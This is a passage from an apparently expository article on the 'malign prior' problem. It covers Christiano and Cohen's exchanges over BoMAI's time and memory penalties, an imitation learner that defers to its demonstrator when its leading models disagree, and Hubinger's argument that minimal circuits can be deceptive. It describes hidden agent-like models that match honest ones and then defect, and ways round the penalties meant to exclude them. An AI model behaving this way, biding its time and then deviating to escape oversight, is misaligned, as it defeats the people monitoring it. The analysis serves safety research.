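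Christiano won $35 for a related point. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to specify and a fast approximation to them takes N bits, where N is much larger. A program that contains the approximation needs N bits, but one that does science needs only a few more than n, because it starts from the laws and deduces the approximation. Cohen agreed that such a program could exist, but argued that doing science honestly must be simpler than doing science and then turning treacherous. Christiano asked for an example of a search for good approximations that no agent with goals would beat on length or speed. Cohen had no complete example, but thought that powerful search methods tend to have short descriptions. This disagreement resembles the one over whether an honest program could make the anthropic update, and is just as hard to settle without writing the programs.

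They also disagreed about how much time the aliens would lose. Cohen was 97 per cent confident that running a prediction method inside a simulated agent would at least double its running time. A doubling adds only one bit to Levin complexity, but BoMAI's prior penalized every step, so it could be decisive. Another commenter suggested a program that lets the aliens write code for the reference machine and then hands control to that code, with no further loss of speed. Only some reference machines allow this. The same commenter thought the penalty probably excluded whole alien civilizations, but not simpler artificial scientists.

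Christiano won another prize, of $90, for pointing out that the prior penalized a model's running time but not the time taken to generate the model's description. A short program could therefore calculate the answers for the first N episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of actions, and store them in a lookup table. Suppose the honest model needs 10^15 steps per episode, and each step multiplies its weight by 0.999. Its weight then falls by a factor of about e^(10^12), while the lookup table avoids most of this penalty and needs only a few extra bits to specify N. Christiano estimated that the time penalty would have no effect until N was a Busy Beaver number, too large for any program of about 10^12 bits to print. Cohen conceded the point and put the chance that agents with goals dominated the original prior at about one in five.

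The published design penalizes memory use instead. A model has an unlimited work tape between episodes but only a fixed number of cells during an episode, and each of those cells multiplies the model's weight by a constant β below 1. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model that gives BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, they prove that with a small enough β, BoMAI's leading model is very likely to be harmless from some episode onwards.

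The theorem doesn't specify which episode. A commenter on the original version pointed out that such a result is consistent with aliens causing trouble any finite number of times, since each intervention reduces their model's weight. The published theorem has the same limitation. Christiano had once expected a limit on memory to exclude programs that simulate universes, but this limit applies only during episodes. A model could compute an inhabited universe between episodes and copy the inhabitants' instructions into the few memory cells available during the next episode.

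### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that tries to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would act, and can hand any decision back to that person. It starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, possibly all the computable ones, and updates their weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it uses only the models with the highest weights. A model is included if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.

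The imitator chooses each possible action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose one model gives action A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator then chooses A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and it asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2.

This deals with a model that waits before deviating. Suppose the simulators' model has matched the honest model for years, then becomes certain of A when the honest model is certain of B. The lowest probability assigned to each action is then zero, so the demonstrator decides. When the demonstrator picks B, the simulators' model is ruled out before it has controlled any action. This works even if the simulators' model had far more weight, provided that α is small enough to keep the honest model among the leading models.

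Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model always stays among the leaders with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If α is a thousandth of w, that is 99.9 per cent. They also limit how often the imitator asks. If θ_t is the probability that it asks at step t, and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\Big] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\,\big(24/w + 12\big)$$

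The sum is finite, so θ_t, the probability of asking, has to shrink towards zero, but the imitator may never stop asking. For example, if θ_t fell like 1/√t, the sum of its cubes would be finite while the expected number of questions grew without limit.

A further theorem shows that if an event, such as a disaster, would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator acting. This requires that the true model stays among the leading models and that the environment doesn't react to whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose an action. The theorem holds however bad the event is, and it doesn't require an environment that restarts after mistakes, as earlier formal work on imitation did.

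The paper illustrates the method with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considers about half a million models of the agent's choices. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. About three steps in eight involved a request from a client, so it asked for help on about 4 per cent of the steps that required a decision.

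Against simulators, the guarantees become extremely weak. If the honest model starts with a weight of 2^-100, α is 2^-110, and there are two possible actions, the limit on the sum is about 2^436. The imitator could ask at every step for longer than any universe is likely to last and still stay within that limit. The theorem about disasters gives protection only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is below about e^(-2^145). Real performance may be much better than these worst cases. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, which raises the true model's weight if many of its rivals disagree with it early on. Simulators would design their model to agree with the true one, so this wouldn't reduce their model's advantage.

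The method also requires the true model to be on the list. If the list contains only programs that run in linear time, the imitator is computable, but a real person may not match any of those programs exactly. Someone has to choose α without knowing w. Asking for help may also defeat the purpose of predicting. In the earlier example, the predictor forecasts what a person in a sealed room will write after a year of thought, so asking that person means waiting the year.

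### Circuits and neural networks

Today's AI systems are made by training neural networks, not by searching through all programs. Training favours some functions over others, which amounts to a prior. Christiano thinks this prior could be malign too. An agent that can think about what kinds of explanation are likely may in effect have a better prior than the training process, so training might select such an agent because it predicts well. The agent's goals could come from anywhere, and the problem could arise without simulators in another universe.

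Speed again looks like a possible defence, because a deceptive program has to check whether it is still in training, which takes computation that an honest program doesn't need. A precise version of the question is whether the smallest circuit (a network of logic gates without loops) that performs a task could ever be deceptive. The obvious way to prove that it couldn't is to show how to remove the hidden agent from any deceptive circuit, leaving a smaller one that still works. *Open question*, a forum post on the problem, explains that no efficient procedure for this exists, because the agent's workings may be too scrambled to find.

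Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that they can be. Suppose the smallest circuit that solves a collection of tasks, such as classifying images from the examples given with each task, first learns a policy and then runs it. Suppose also that the policy it learns for one of these tasks is deceptive. Hubinger combines the tasks into one and shows that the same circuit is the smallest that solves the combined task, so the smallest circuit for that task is deceptive on some inputs. Limiting the circuit's size does not force it to search for small or fast policies.

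One critic asked why the smallest circuit would learn when it could contain the right policies from the start, perhaps in a lookup table. Hubinger answered that a table grows with the number of tasks, so a learning method eventually takes fewer gates. The critic suspected that good built-in rules would still beat learning. Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't depend on the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property of a policy. The proof therefore assumes that there is a danger in the collection and shows that it carries over to a single task.

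Ordinary training usually fixes the size of the network in advance, and with it the computation per pass, and then adjusts the parameters to fit the data. It doesn't look for the smallest circuit either. No network of realistic size could compute the history of an inhabited universe, so training can't produce one that contains Christiano's original simulators. It might still produce a compact agent with goals, but whether it does depends more on the data and the training method than on how many bits it takes to describe another universe's physics.
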